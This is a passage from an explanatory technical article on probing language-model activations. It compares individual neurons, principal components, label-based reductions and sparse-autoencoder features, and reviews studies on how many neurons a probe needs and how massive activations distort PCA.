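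Now suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each equal to 0.1y plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on k of them has accuracy Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. One neuron gives 54%, ten give 62%, and reaching 80% takes 71. Ranking the neurons doesn't help, because they are all equally good. They share the label but not the noise, so the direction of greatest variance is their sum, with λ = 2 compared with 1 for every other direction. A probe on the first component therefore gives 84%, as much as a probe on the whole layer.

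| | One good neuron, one noisy neuron | A hundred weak neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Best single neuron | 84% | 54% |
| Ten neurons | – | 62% |
| First component | 50% | 84% |
| Whole layer | 84% | 84% |
| First component's share of the variance | 98% | 2% |

The bottom row shows that retained variance is not a reliable way to judge a reduction. A reduction can keep 98% of a layer's variance and still lose everything useful to a probe, because that information can lie entirely in a component with the other 2%.

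Standardising the neurons before PCA only partly helps with the noisy neuron. Both neurons then have a variance of 1, and even a slight chance correlation between them makes the first component an equal mixture of the two. A probe on that mixture reaches 72% accuracy, which is still worse than the good neuron alone. Standardising stops PCA from favouring neurons with large activations, but PCA still favours groups of neurons that vary together. If the layer also contained a copy of the noisy neuron, the two copies would dominate the first component and accuracy would fall back to 50%. Standardising changes nothing for the hundred weak neurons, since they already have the same variance.

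### Reductions that use the labels

The simplest label-based reduction projects the layer onto δ, the vector of signed differences between the class means. A ranking by mean difference uses δ only to choose neurons, while the projection uses all of its entries as weights. It gives zero weight to the noisy neuron, whose average is the same in both classes, and equal weights to the hundred weak neurons, so it reaches 84% in both cases.

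For two classes, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) projects onto Σ⁻¹δ instead, the direction that gives A − B in the earlier A, B, C example. With more than two classes, LDA looks for directions that separate the class means as widely as possible relative to the spread within classes. For k classes, there are at most k − 1 such directions. For a yes-or-no label, LDA reduces the layer to a single number, so the reduction already serves as the probe once a threshold is added to turn that number into a prediction.

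Label-based directions must be estimated from labelled data, which is often scarce. With 200 labelled examples, the estimated direction between the means gives roughly 79% on the hundred weak neurons, because errors in the 100 averages add up. LDA gives only about 72%, since it also has to estimate how the 100 neurons vary together. The first component does no better from the same 200 examples, but PCA can also use unlabelled text. From 10,000 unlabelled examples, it recovers the right direction almost perfectly, and a few labels are then enough to set the threshold. This is probably the best argument for using PCA before probing, although it only works when the property accounts for a lot of variance.

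Random projection draws m directions at random, without using labels or activations to choose them, and keeps the weighted sum along each. With enough directions, this roughly preserves the distances between examples. For the hundred weak neurons, ten random directions average about 62%, the same as ten neurons. Random projection is a useful control because, if a network's neurons are no more special than arbitrary directions, ten neurons chosen at random should do about as well as ten random weighted sums.

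### Why neurons might be natural units

The case for preferring neurons to other directions starts with the MLP's nonlinearity, which treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. This makes the neuron axes a privileged basis for the hidden layer. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so it leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0.7, −0.7) into (0.7, 0), which points in a different direction.

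The next premise is that training takes advantage of this. If a feature lies along one neuron's axis, the nonlinearity doesn't distort it, and a threshold on that neuron can remove weak interference from other features. So a property the network represents should be more likely to appear in one or a few hidden units than in a few arbitrary directions. This argument doesn't apply to the hidden state passed between layers.

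The premise about training is the weakest, because training might not line features up with neurons even when there is a reason to. Gurnee and colleagues say only that a privileged basis makes it "more likely" that neurons are independently meaningful, and superposition is one reason they might not be. The hundred weak neurons could equally be hidden units behind a nonlinearity.

The matrix after the hidden layer computes weighted sums of all the hidden units' activations, so the rest of the network never receives one unit's activation by itself. In that sense, a probe on weighted sums is closer to what the network does than a probe on ten units.

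Some experimental evidence suggests that the axes matter. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes 180 AlexNet and MyrtleCNN image classifiers. Some were trained to align a layer with the same layer of a reference network, and others to misalign it as much as possible. The aligned networks classified images better at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This fits the claim that some axes are better for the task than others, though part of the gap may exist because deliberately misaligning a layer harms the network. The result also doesn't show that individual axes correspond to properties someone would want to probe for.

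Rotating a layer doesn't change its PCA component scores, apart from arbitrary signs, because the eigenvectors rotate with the layer. PCA therefore loses nothing on the residual stream, where the neuron axes should be arbitrary, but it can't exploit the axes of MLP hidden units, which may be informative. Standardising each neuron first removes this invariance, because it rescales the layer along the neuron axes.

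### Residual coordinates that stand out

Elhage and colleagues counted the residual-stream coordinates that take extreme values and also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of a token's vector would look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. In their 200-million-parameter model the kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

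Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the heavy tails moved from the residual stream to the coordinates in which the layers compute. Transformers evidently don't need special residual coordinates to work, which is part of why Elhage and colleagues suspected that these coordinates came from the optimiser, Adam. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the reasoning. Rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation yields the same network under plain stochastic gradient descent, but a different one under Adam.

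Some of the largest values are massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), who described them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations in the hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In that model, they appear in just two coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They emerge suddenly in an early layer and stay nearly constant through the middle layers.

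The values are also nearly the same for every input. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. When Sun and colleagues set that model's massive activations to zero, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72% to 37.5%. Replacing the activations with their averages didn't change accuracy. The network depends on these activations as constants, but they contain almost no information about the text.

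Massive activations differ from the outlier coordinates that earlier work described, which take fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates by the usual definition in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

For probing, whether a given model has massive activations matters more than whether they serve a purpose or are an accident of training. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention layers did not develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the same kind of outlier formed inside that channel, in a fixed coordinate at the starting token.

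### What very large activations do to PCA

Suppose one token in every 128 has a value of −1,277.5 in some coordinate, and the others have values near zero. The variance of that coordinate is about

(1/128) × (127/128) × 1,277.5² ≈ 12,650

An ordinary coordinate in LLaMA2-13B has a standard deviation of about 0.7, or a variance of about 0.5. The outlier coordinate therefore has as much variance as 25,000 ordinary ones, which is several times the number in the layer, so the first principal component will point roughly along it.

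Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters in practice. In the middle layers of ten language models, the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They also recomputed it for several models after leaving out the first token of each text:

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
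| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the first component's variance came from the difference between the first token and the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the tokeniser's special tokens as well as the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance to 14.9%. Leaving out the first token hardly reduced the share in Pythia or Qwen. In Llama, the share stayed at 91% without the first token when the marker that normally opens each text was turned off. The share also depends on the layer, and was only 11% in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B.

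A common rule for choosing m is to keep enough components to retain 95% of the variance. Applied to all tokens of GPT-2, this rule would keep only one component, which mostly indicates whether a token comes first in the text. Fixing m in advance is much safer, because with 20 components, massive activations take up one or perhaps a few and the rest can represent other information.

Delisle and Tan's probing results also suggest that removing the first component loses little information about the labels. They trained sparse autoencoders with and without that component and fitted probes on the 20 most informative units of each. For every model, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks differed by less than one percentage point between the two.

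### What they do to mean-difference scores

Mean-difference scores have a similar weakness, and its severity depends on the pooling. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the starting token. Mean pooling over a text of T tokens turns an activation of −1,277.5 into about −1,277.5/T, so this coordinate's value depends on the length of the text. If French sentences had 25 tokens and the others 20, its averages would be −51 and −64. The difference of 13 would far exceed the French neuron's 1.8 in the earlier example, and the coordinate would rank first because of sentence length rather than language.

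Standardising would not solve this, because the coordinate would still separate the two groups by length. Leaving the starting token out of the average would solve it for this model, and so would matching the lengths of positive and negative examples.

Last-token pooling usually avoids the starting token, but it can still pick up massive activations at other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first full stop, which is often the last token when each example is a single sentence. If positive examples tend to end in a full stop and negative ones in a question mark, two coordinates will have very large mean differences.

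The other coordinates at such a token may also be of little use. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, once a massive activation emerges, the token's whole hidden state keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. Much of that constancy must come from the massive coordinates, which dominate any measure of direction, so the smaller coordinates could still differ between texts.

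All of these results concern the hidden state passed between layers, not the MLP's hidden units.

### A study in favour of principal components

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020, revised 2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, argue that principal components are a better basis than neurons for explaining a network. They ranked both by variance and compared them in three ways in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

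- **Variance explained.** In the layer called fc1, it took 42 components to account for 80% of the variance, but 2,782 neurons.
- **Ablation.** They removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components did more damage.
- **Interpretability.** They showed 22 people two series of images for each component or neuron. One series ran in order from low to high values and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the coherent one. On average they did better with components in every layer, and the gap was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

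The comparison of 42 components with 2,782 neurons is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. PCA chooses its components to retain as much variance as possible, so no set of 42 neurons could have retained more. The measure also counts only each neuron's own variance, not how well it predicts the other neurons. If a layer had 100 identical neurons, any one of them would determine the whole layer but count as explaining only 1% of the variance. The measure therefore understates how well a few neurons can represent a layer with many redundant ones.

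The ablation test comes closer to showing what the network uses, but it has a similar bias. Ablating the top components removes more variance than ablating the same number of neurons, and a larger disturbance would probably do more damage.

For probing, the main limitation is that Dey and colleagues ranked neurons by variance, without using labels. Someone fitting a probe would rank them by how well they separate the classes. In the two-neuron example above, ranking by variance selects the useless neuron, as PCA does, while ranking by mean difference selects the good one. The user study fairly tests whether people can make sense of a component, but a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on that. Dey and colleagues also limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet".

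*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, applied PCA to a synthetic set of edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle, while independent component analysis, which doesn't force its directions to be at right angles, recovered all three. This is also a reason not to expect too much of individual components when interpreting them separately. It matters less for a linear probe, which can combine the components it receives into any direction they span.

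The AlexNet study's evidence that neurons are strongly correlated does carry over. If 42 directions contain 80% of the variance in fc1, its neurons cannot be varying independently, and this correlation could help either kind of probe.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, compared neurons with principal components more directly. They fitted linear probes for new image-recognition tasks to the next-to-last layer of image classifiers, using either k random neurons or the first k principal components. Once k was large enough, the random neurons did about as well as the components.

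However, "large enough" can mean hundreds of neurons. On CIFAR10, a task with ten kinds of object, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's layer (about 410) came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, it took 80% of the layer to reach nine-tenths of the full accuracy. These neurons were chosen without ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how ten well-chosen neurons would compare with ten components.

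## How much accuracy a few neurons keep

For many properties of text, a probe on a few dozen well-chosen neurons is within a few percentage points of the accuracy of a probe on thousands, and for some properties a single neuron does nearly as well. Other properties need hundreds of neurons before accuracy levels off.

A small probe's score is hard to interpret without two others for comparison. A probe on the whole layer, or on several layers, gives the accuracy ceiling. A probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much the ranking contributed, because a few hundred random neurons can predict an easy property quite well.

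### Early results on word-level tasks

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever used individual neurons of an LSTM to classify the sentiment of reviews. Dalvi and colleagues then ranked LSTM neurons for grammatical categories, and Durrani and colleagues extended that work to four pretrained language models: the recurrent ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, BERT and XLNet. Durrani and colleagues counted each hidden-state coordinate in every layer as a neuron, which gave between 3,072 and 9,984 neurons per model.

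The experiments used four tasks that involve labeling every word in a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging is the most familiar. Semantic tagging uses labels such as "location" and "event", and chunking divides a sentence into short phrases. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed syntactic role and comes close to parsing the whole sentence.

When they looked for the smallest sufficient set of top-ranked neurons, they tried a tolerance of two percentage points as well as the half-point tolerance described earlier. In BERT, the results on test data were:

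| Task | All 9,984 neurons | Half-point tolerance | Two-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 95.9% with 400 | 93.7% with 250 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1% | 92.1% with 400 | 91.4% with 250 |
| Chunking | 95.0% | 95.0% with 1,000 | 93.5% with 600 |
| CCG supertags | 92.2% | 92.4% with 1,500 | 91.7% with 698 |

A set of 400 neurons is only 4% of BERT's coordinates, but it is about half the size of a single layer, which has 768. Sets of 1,000 and 1,500 neurons are larger than one layer and almost as large as two, respectively. The results therefore show that a probe on all 13 layers has many redundant inputs, but not that a handful of neurons would be enough.

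Durrani and colleagues conclude that simple lexical properties are encoded in fewer neurons than syntax is. The number of labels may explain part of the difference, since a probe can use more inputs when it has more labels to separate. There are a few dozen part-of-speech tags but hundreds of CCG supertags. Comparing labels within one task reduces this problem. In part-of-speech tagging, interjections and the word "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns in all four models. That isn't surprising for "to", which a probe can recognise from the word itself.

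In their test with the original weights, the top 20% of neurons in BERT reached 90.2% accuracy for parts of speech, compared with 28.5% for a random 20% and 16.9% for the bottom 20%. For CCG supertags, the respective accuracies were 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%.

The large gap for parts of speech is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was not retrained. A random fifth of the neurons has only about a fifth of the probe's total weight, so the gap mostly reflects where the original probe put its weights. A probe retrained on the random neurons might have done much better.

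### When random subsets do as well

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), Arps, Samih and colleagues did retrain the probe for each subset. Their neurons were again hidden-state coordinates from all layers, mainly in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In their chunking task, the probe had to predict whether a word begins a phrase, ends one, lies inside one or forms one by itself. A probe using all the neurons was 95.9% accurate, or 90.7% when it also had to predict the type of phrase. These scores depend a good deal on what the network learned, because probes on a BERT with random weights reached only 68.6% and 52.0%.

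A probe on 20 to 30% of the neurons matched the full probe's accuracy, and it made very little difference whether those neurons were ranked highest, ranked lowest, or chosen at random.

This weakens the case for any particular ranking. A ranking is supposed to put the neurons with the most information about a property first. If random neurons do just as well, the high score of the top neurons reflects the network as a whole and gives no reason to think that the property is located in them. The score also couldn't show that one ranking is better than another, since even a reversed ranking would score well.

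However, the test is not very sensitive with so many neurons, because even an excellent ranking can make little difference. In a model with 13 layers of 768 coordinates, 20 to 30% is 2,000 to 3,000 neurons, as many as in three or four whole layers.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ten good neurons have activation 0.5y plus noise, and 990 weak ones have 0.1y plus noise, where each neuron's noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe on g good neurons and h weak ones has accuracy

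Φ(√(0.25g + 0.01h))

with Φ as in the earlier examples. A perfect ranking takes the ten good neurons first, while a random set contains about one good neuron in every hundred.

| Neurons | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 54% |
| 10 | 94% | 63% |
| 100 | 97% | 86% |
| 300 | 99% | 97% |

The ranking changes accuracy by 31 points with ten neurons, but seems to make almost no difference with 300. The information in weak neurons adds up, as in the earlier example with a hundred of them.

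Information spread across many neurons in this way would explain what Arps and colleagues found. It would also explain why a random fifth of the neurons in a ResNet50 layer did nearly as well as the whole layer in Nanda and colleagues' image-recognition tests. Neither result rules out a small group of much better neurons. Finding such a group requires comparing a few top-ranked neurons with the same number of random ones.

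### One to eight neurons

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison for MLP hidden units in Pythia models. For each combination of property and model, they took the F1 score from the best layer, then averaged these scores.

| Neurons | Random | Largest mean differences | Largest L1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 |
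| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 |

The single neuron with the largest mean difference did better than eight random neurons. Adding seven more top-ranked neurons raised F1 by less than 0.1, so on average one neuron achieves most of the performance of eight.

The random neurons did far better than chance. A probe that labels every example positive has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positive examples. This F1 averages roughly 0.33 across these datasets, compared with 0.573 for one random neuron.

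The experiment probably overstates how well random neurons do, for two reasons. The random neurons were drawn from a pool that the mean-difference filter described earlier had already narrowed to promising candidates. Gurnee and colleagues also reported the best layer for each property, so in a network with 32 layers, the random result is the best of 32 draws. The advantage of ranking over random choice is therefore likely to be larger than the table shows.

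The comparison uses at most eight neurons and includes no probe on the whole layer, so it doesn't show how much of the layer's accuracy those eight neurons keep. The averages also combine properties that one neuron predicts almost perfectly with others that one neuron barely predicts.

### Selected neurons from every layer

*SPIN* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds text classifiers from neurons in many layers. It fits an L1-penalised probe to each layer, selects the neurons with the largest weights, and trains a final probe on the selected neurons from all layers together.

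They compared this selection with random choice in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on telling positive film reviews from negative ones in the IMDb dataset. Their best configuration for this model and task used MLP hidden units, averaged over all the tokens in a review.

| Neurons per layer | Total | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 69.9% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 240 | 74.8% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 480 | 82.8% | 94.4% |
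| 50 | 2,400 | 87.0% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 91.0% | 94.6% |

The 48 selected neurons did better than 4,800 random ones, which is strong evidence that ranking matters for this task. The gap between selected and random neurons shrank from 24 points to less than 4 as the sets grew, much as it did in the invented layer above. Someone who tested only the largest sets would have concluded that the ranking hardly mattered.

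Using 48 neurons gave an accuracy within about one percentage point of the 94.9% reached by the best version of the method. That version kept neurons until they accounted for 40% of each layer's total absolute weight, which Jiao and colleagues say selects about 3% of the neurons.

It is harder to say how these scores compare with a full-layer probe. The baseline in the paper is a classifier on the hidden state of the last layer, read at the final token in the case of GPT2-XL, and its accuracy on IMDb was 91.9%. The method differs from that baseline in its layers, its pooling and the kind of neuron, as well as in using fewer neurons per layer. When Jiao and colleagues used selected neurons from only one layer, the best of the first 32 reached 94.1%. Most of the three-point advantage therefore didn't depend on combining layers. (When they considered all 48 layers, the best single layer scored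 only 92.4%, which is odd, because those 48 include the first 32.)

The results after fine-tuning, which trains the network itself further on the task, also suggest that the choice of layer explains much of the advantage. On IMDb, the method beat the last-layer baseline by 2.8 to 7.1 points in eight models without fine-tuning, but by at most 1.0 point in three fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains the last layer to make the label easy to read, so there is less to gain from using other layers.

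Using few neurons saves little computation when classifying a text, because running the language model takes far more computation than running the probe. Stopping the model at an earlier layer saves more. Accuracy was 94.7% with neurons from only the first 60% of GPT2-XL's layers, and 89.7% with neurons from only the first 20%.

### Detecting machine-written text with BERT

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, from September 2026, compares a few selected neurons with a probe on all of them. The probe classifies text as written by a human or by a language model. Its inputs are the 9,216 coordinates of BERT's hidden states, from 12 layers, at the special token that starts every text. BERT itself was not trained for the task.

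The study covers six text generators, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, with 7,500 texts for each, half of them written by people. For each generator, it ran L1 selection on 15 different splits of the data and kept the neurons selected in at least 12, which left 45 to 62 neurons. Probes on those neurons were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes on all 9,216 neurons.

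These scores may be slightly too high, because the final choice of neurons combines selections from 15 splits, and texts in one split's test set were used to select neurons in others. The effect is probably small with thousands of texts per generator. It can't arise in a second experiment, which tested the probes on families of generators that weren't used for selection or training.

| Held-out family | Selected neurons | All 9,216 | Selected only | Share of accuracy above 50% that remains |
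|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 119 | 88.6% | 76.3% | 68% |
| GPT | 91 | 98.2% | 88.8% | 80% |
| LLaMA | 125 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 88% |
| Mistral | 106 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 76% |
| MPT | 110 | 99.1% | 85.7% | 73% |

The paper describes the selected neurons as retaining 86 to 94% of the full probe's accuracy. This is a ratio of raw accuracies, and guessing would already give 50% accuracy if the test sets are balanced like the data for the six generators. The selected neurons keep 68 to 88% of the full probe's accuracy above 50%, as listed in the last column.

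The difference is even larger in terms of errors. For the GPT family, the error rate rises about sixfold, from 1.8% to 11.2%. Someone building a detector would have little reason to accept that increase to save a few thousand multiplications per text. The result is still notable for someone trying to understand BERT, because about 1% of its coordinates do this well on generators they were not selected for.

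The main results use random sets of the same size as a control only for interventions on the activations, not for accuracy. Without the accuracy of 50 or 100 random coordinates, we can't tell how much of the performance is due to the selection. Given the results for chunking, random coordinates could do fairly well.

### Which properties need one neuron and which need many

Gurnee and colleagues also used adaptive thresholding to train a series of probes for each property, starting with 256 neurons and ending with one. The number of neurons needed depended heavily on the kind of property.

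Single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, identify a text's language, a code file's programming language or a document's type. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

Averaging activations over many tokens makes these properties easier to predict. Suppose a neuron's activation is higher on French tokens by only 0.2 standard deviations. A prediction from one token would be right 54% of the time. If the tokens were independent, a prediction from the average of 512 tokens would be right 99% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √512, or about 23. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but averaging still helps explain why even random neurons can classify long reviews. It doesn't explain all of the single-neuron results, however. Gurnee and colleagues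 also recorded activations token by token and found neurons that were active almost only on French text, or almost only on Go code.

Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons on 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", using negative examples that contained one of the two words next to a different word. Many individual neurons in early layers separated the phrase from these examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases. A detector for ordinary text therefore needs a few neurons, even though one is enough to tell a phrase from the negative examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski's high AUC for neurons on 1,500 phrases is consistent with these results.

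**Grammatical categories.** Many neurons correspond only roughly to the categories in a grammar book. In the largest Pythia model, the neuron identified by a probe for passive verbs had high recall but low precision, because it was active on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. The neuron identified by a probe for verbs had high precision but low recall, because it was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. In both cases, a probe needs more neurons to correct the mismatch.

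To predict a person's gender, occupation or sport, the probe used only the activations on the surname. Single neurons predicted some of these properties well, but only in large enough models.

Probes on many neurons predicted fairly accurately whether a particular prefix or suffix was present and whether a factual statement was false, but Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that predicted either one well.

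### The effect of model size

On average, predicting a property of the text took fewer neurons in larger Pythia models, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The difficulty of predicting parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. Some very simple properties needed fewer neurons in the smallest models than in the largest.

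Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that networks learn features in order of how much they help to predict text, so larger networks also learn the less helpful ones. Even the smallest model would then learn parts of speech, but only a larger one would learn facts about individual people. The other explanation, neuron splitting, has the opposite effect. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model but only one in the small model.

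The best single neuron in a larger model can also be expected to score higher because it is chosen from more neurons, even if those neurons are no more specialised. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 MLP hidden units and the largest has 524,288, and Gurnee and colleagues reported the best result over all layers. If neurons' scores for a property were random draws from the same Gaussian distribution, the best of 12,288 would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 524,288 about 4.7.

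Their random baseline for the sweep doesn't correct for this, because it projects the layer onto k random directions without picking the best from a large pool. For the two-word phrases in the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, they made a fairer comparison between the 50 best neurons and the 50 best directions from a randomly mixed version of the layer. The neurons predicted the phrases better. This supports the view that the neuron axes are special, but it covers only one model size.

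A larger pool can't be the whole explanation. It should help with every property, so it doesn't account for the simple properties that became harder to predict from a few neurons.

The settings that worked best for Jiao and colleagues fit the average trend. For short film-review extracts, the best share of each layer's total weight was 80% in the smallest GPT-2 model, 60% in the medium one and 30% in GPT2-XL. The best share was also lower in the largest GPT-2 model than in the smallest for their other two tasks, and the same was true of all three tasks in the Flan-T5 family. This evidence is indirect because they also tuned the L1 penalty for each model, and a smaller share of a wider layer can still mean more neurons.

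Durrani and colleagues found no relationship between a model's size and the number of neurons it needed. For parts of speech, the four models needed between 368 and 430 neurons, although the largest had more than three times as many neurons in total as the smallest. These models cover a much narrower range of sizes than the Pythia models, and part of speech is one of the properties for which Gurnee and colleagues also saw little change.

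### Why some properties are easier

Properties that help predict almost every word seem most likely to have their own neuron. Detecting that a text is in French can improve a language model's prediction of nearly every token, and confusing French with something else would hurt those predictions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that avoiding such confusion justifies dedicating a whole neuron to French.

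Phrases are different because they far outnumber neurons. At most one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases that share a neuron never activate it at the same token. The network can therefore store many phrases on the same neurons, with each phrase distinguished by which combination is active. A probe then needs one neuron when the negative examples are few and similar, and several when they are varied.

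Other properties need several neurons because the experimenter's label combines things that the network represents separately. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports but suggest that a model may have no single neuron for athletes in general. A probe for "athlete" would then have to add up the neurons for football, baseball and so on. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases accuracy would be poor with one neuron and good with several, as it would be for a property spread over polysemantic neurons. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the athlete case from polysemantic neurons, because each athlete would activate only one sport neuron, but it can't distinguish the footballer case, because all three neurons would be active at once.

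A property can also be hard to find in a few MLP neurons because the network doesn't have to compute it there. Prefixes and suffixes belong to individual tokens, so each token's input embedding already contains this information. Gurnee and colleagues think this is why they found no dedicated neurons for prefixes or suffixes.

For false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. In this case, the researchers suspect that the probe was combining many faint signs that the statement had ended unexpectedly, and that the network had no feature for falsehood.

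## Neurons, principal components and learned features on the same tasks

A small probe can also take the top k units of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder as inputs. These learned features should be easier to interpret than neurons. Several recent experiments compare learned features with a full-layer probe, and one compares them with neurons.

### Learned features as probe inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's activation vector x and computes

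z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E expands x into a much longer vector z, and D maps z back to x̂, an approximation of x. Training, which uses no labels, adjusts both matrices so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of z are zero. For Gemma 2 9B, a language model whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, published SAEs have between 16,000 and about a million units. In one with 131,000 units, a token activates only 114 on average, a figure called L0. Many SAEs use a variant of ReLU, such as one that keeps a unit at zero until its input passes a learned threshold.

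A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and tries to reproduce the MLP's output.

Like a probe on 16 neurons, a probe on 16 SAE units uses the top-ranked units and has only 16 weights to fit. But each SAE unit is a weighted sum of the whole layer, followed by a threshold, so the probe still needs every coordinate of the layer, as it would with principal components. For Gemma 2 9B, computing 16 units takes about 57,000 multiplications before the probe applies its own 16 weights.

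Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different units if they start from different random weights. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that reduces this variation. Neurons and principal components don't have this problem, because neurons are part of the network and principal components depend only on the network and the data.

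### The 113-task benchmark

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five other methods on the hidden state of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their 113 tasks include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an answer to a science question is correct, which sport an athlete plays, and whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase.

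For each task, they ranked the SAE's units by mean difference on the training set, kept the top k, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Average AUC rose with k and L0 but hardly changed with the number of units in the SAE. They chose k = 16 and k = 128 for SAEs of three sizes, giving six SAE probes per task.

The five baselines all started from the whole layer:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
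- PCA with 1 to 100 components, followed by logistic regression without a penalty
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples
- boosted decision trees
- a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

Each baseline had ten possible settings. For every task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures how much SAE probes add to good baselines.

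On the full training sets, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The average can fall because the probe that scores best on validation data may do worse on test data, and six extra candidates make it more likely that one scores best by chance. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had used test scores to choose L0 and k, which favours the SAE probes. In a direct comparison, the best baseline still beat the best SAE probe on average.

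Many of the tasks are too easy to separate good methods from slightly worse ones. Logistic regression on the whole layer reaches an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 tasks for which Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores, so differences in average AUC come mostly from the harder half of the benchmark. Some tasks are easy for reasons unrelated to the label. A single SAE unit that apparently responds to text length scored between 0.988 and 0.991 on three news-topic tasks.

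### PCA against the whole layer

Logistic regression on the whole layer had the highest test AUC more often than any other baseline, including PCA. Reducing the layer first was therefore usually not the best choice, even with up to 100 components, though a count of wins doesn't measure how far behind PCA was.

One likely reason is that an L2 penalty already does something similar to PCA, only more gently. This is easiest to see in ridge regression, the version of the penalised probe that predicts a number instead of a class. Compared with an unpenalised fit, it multiplies the weight on component j by

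λⱼ / (λⱼ + α)

where λⱼ is the component's variance and α is the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 keep 99%, 50% and 1% of their weight. PCA followed by an unpenalised fit multiplies the first m weights by 1 and the rest by 0. If a low-variance component predicts the label well, a penalised probe can still make some use of it, but a probe on the first m components can't. The formula isn't exact for logistic regression, but the penalty works in much the same way.

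The benchmark also did not test the best argument given earlier for PCA, that it can benefit from unlabelled text. Kantamneni and colleagues capped the number of components at the number of training examples, so they evidently computed the components from those examples alone.

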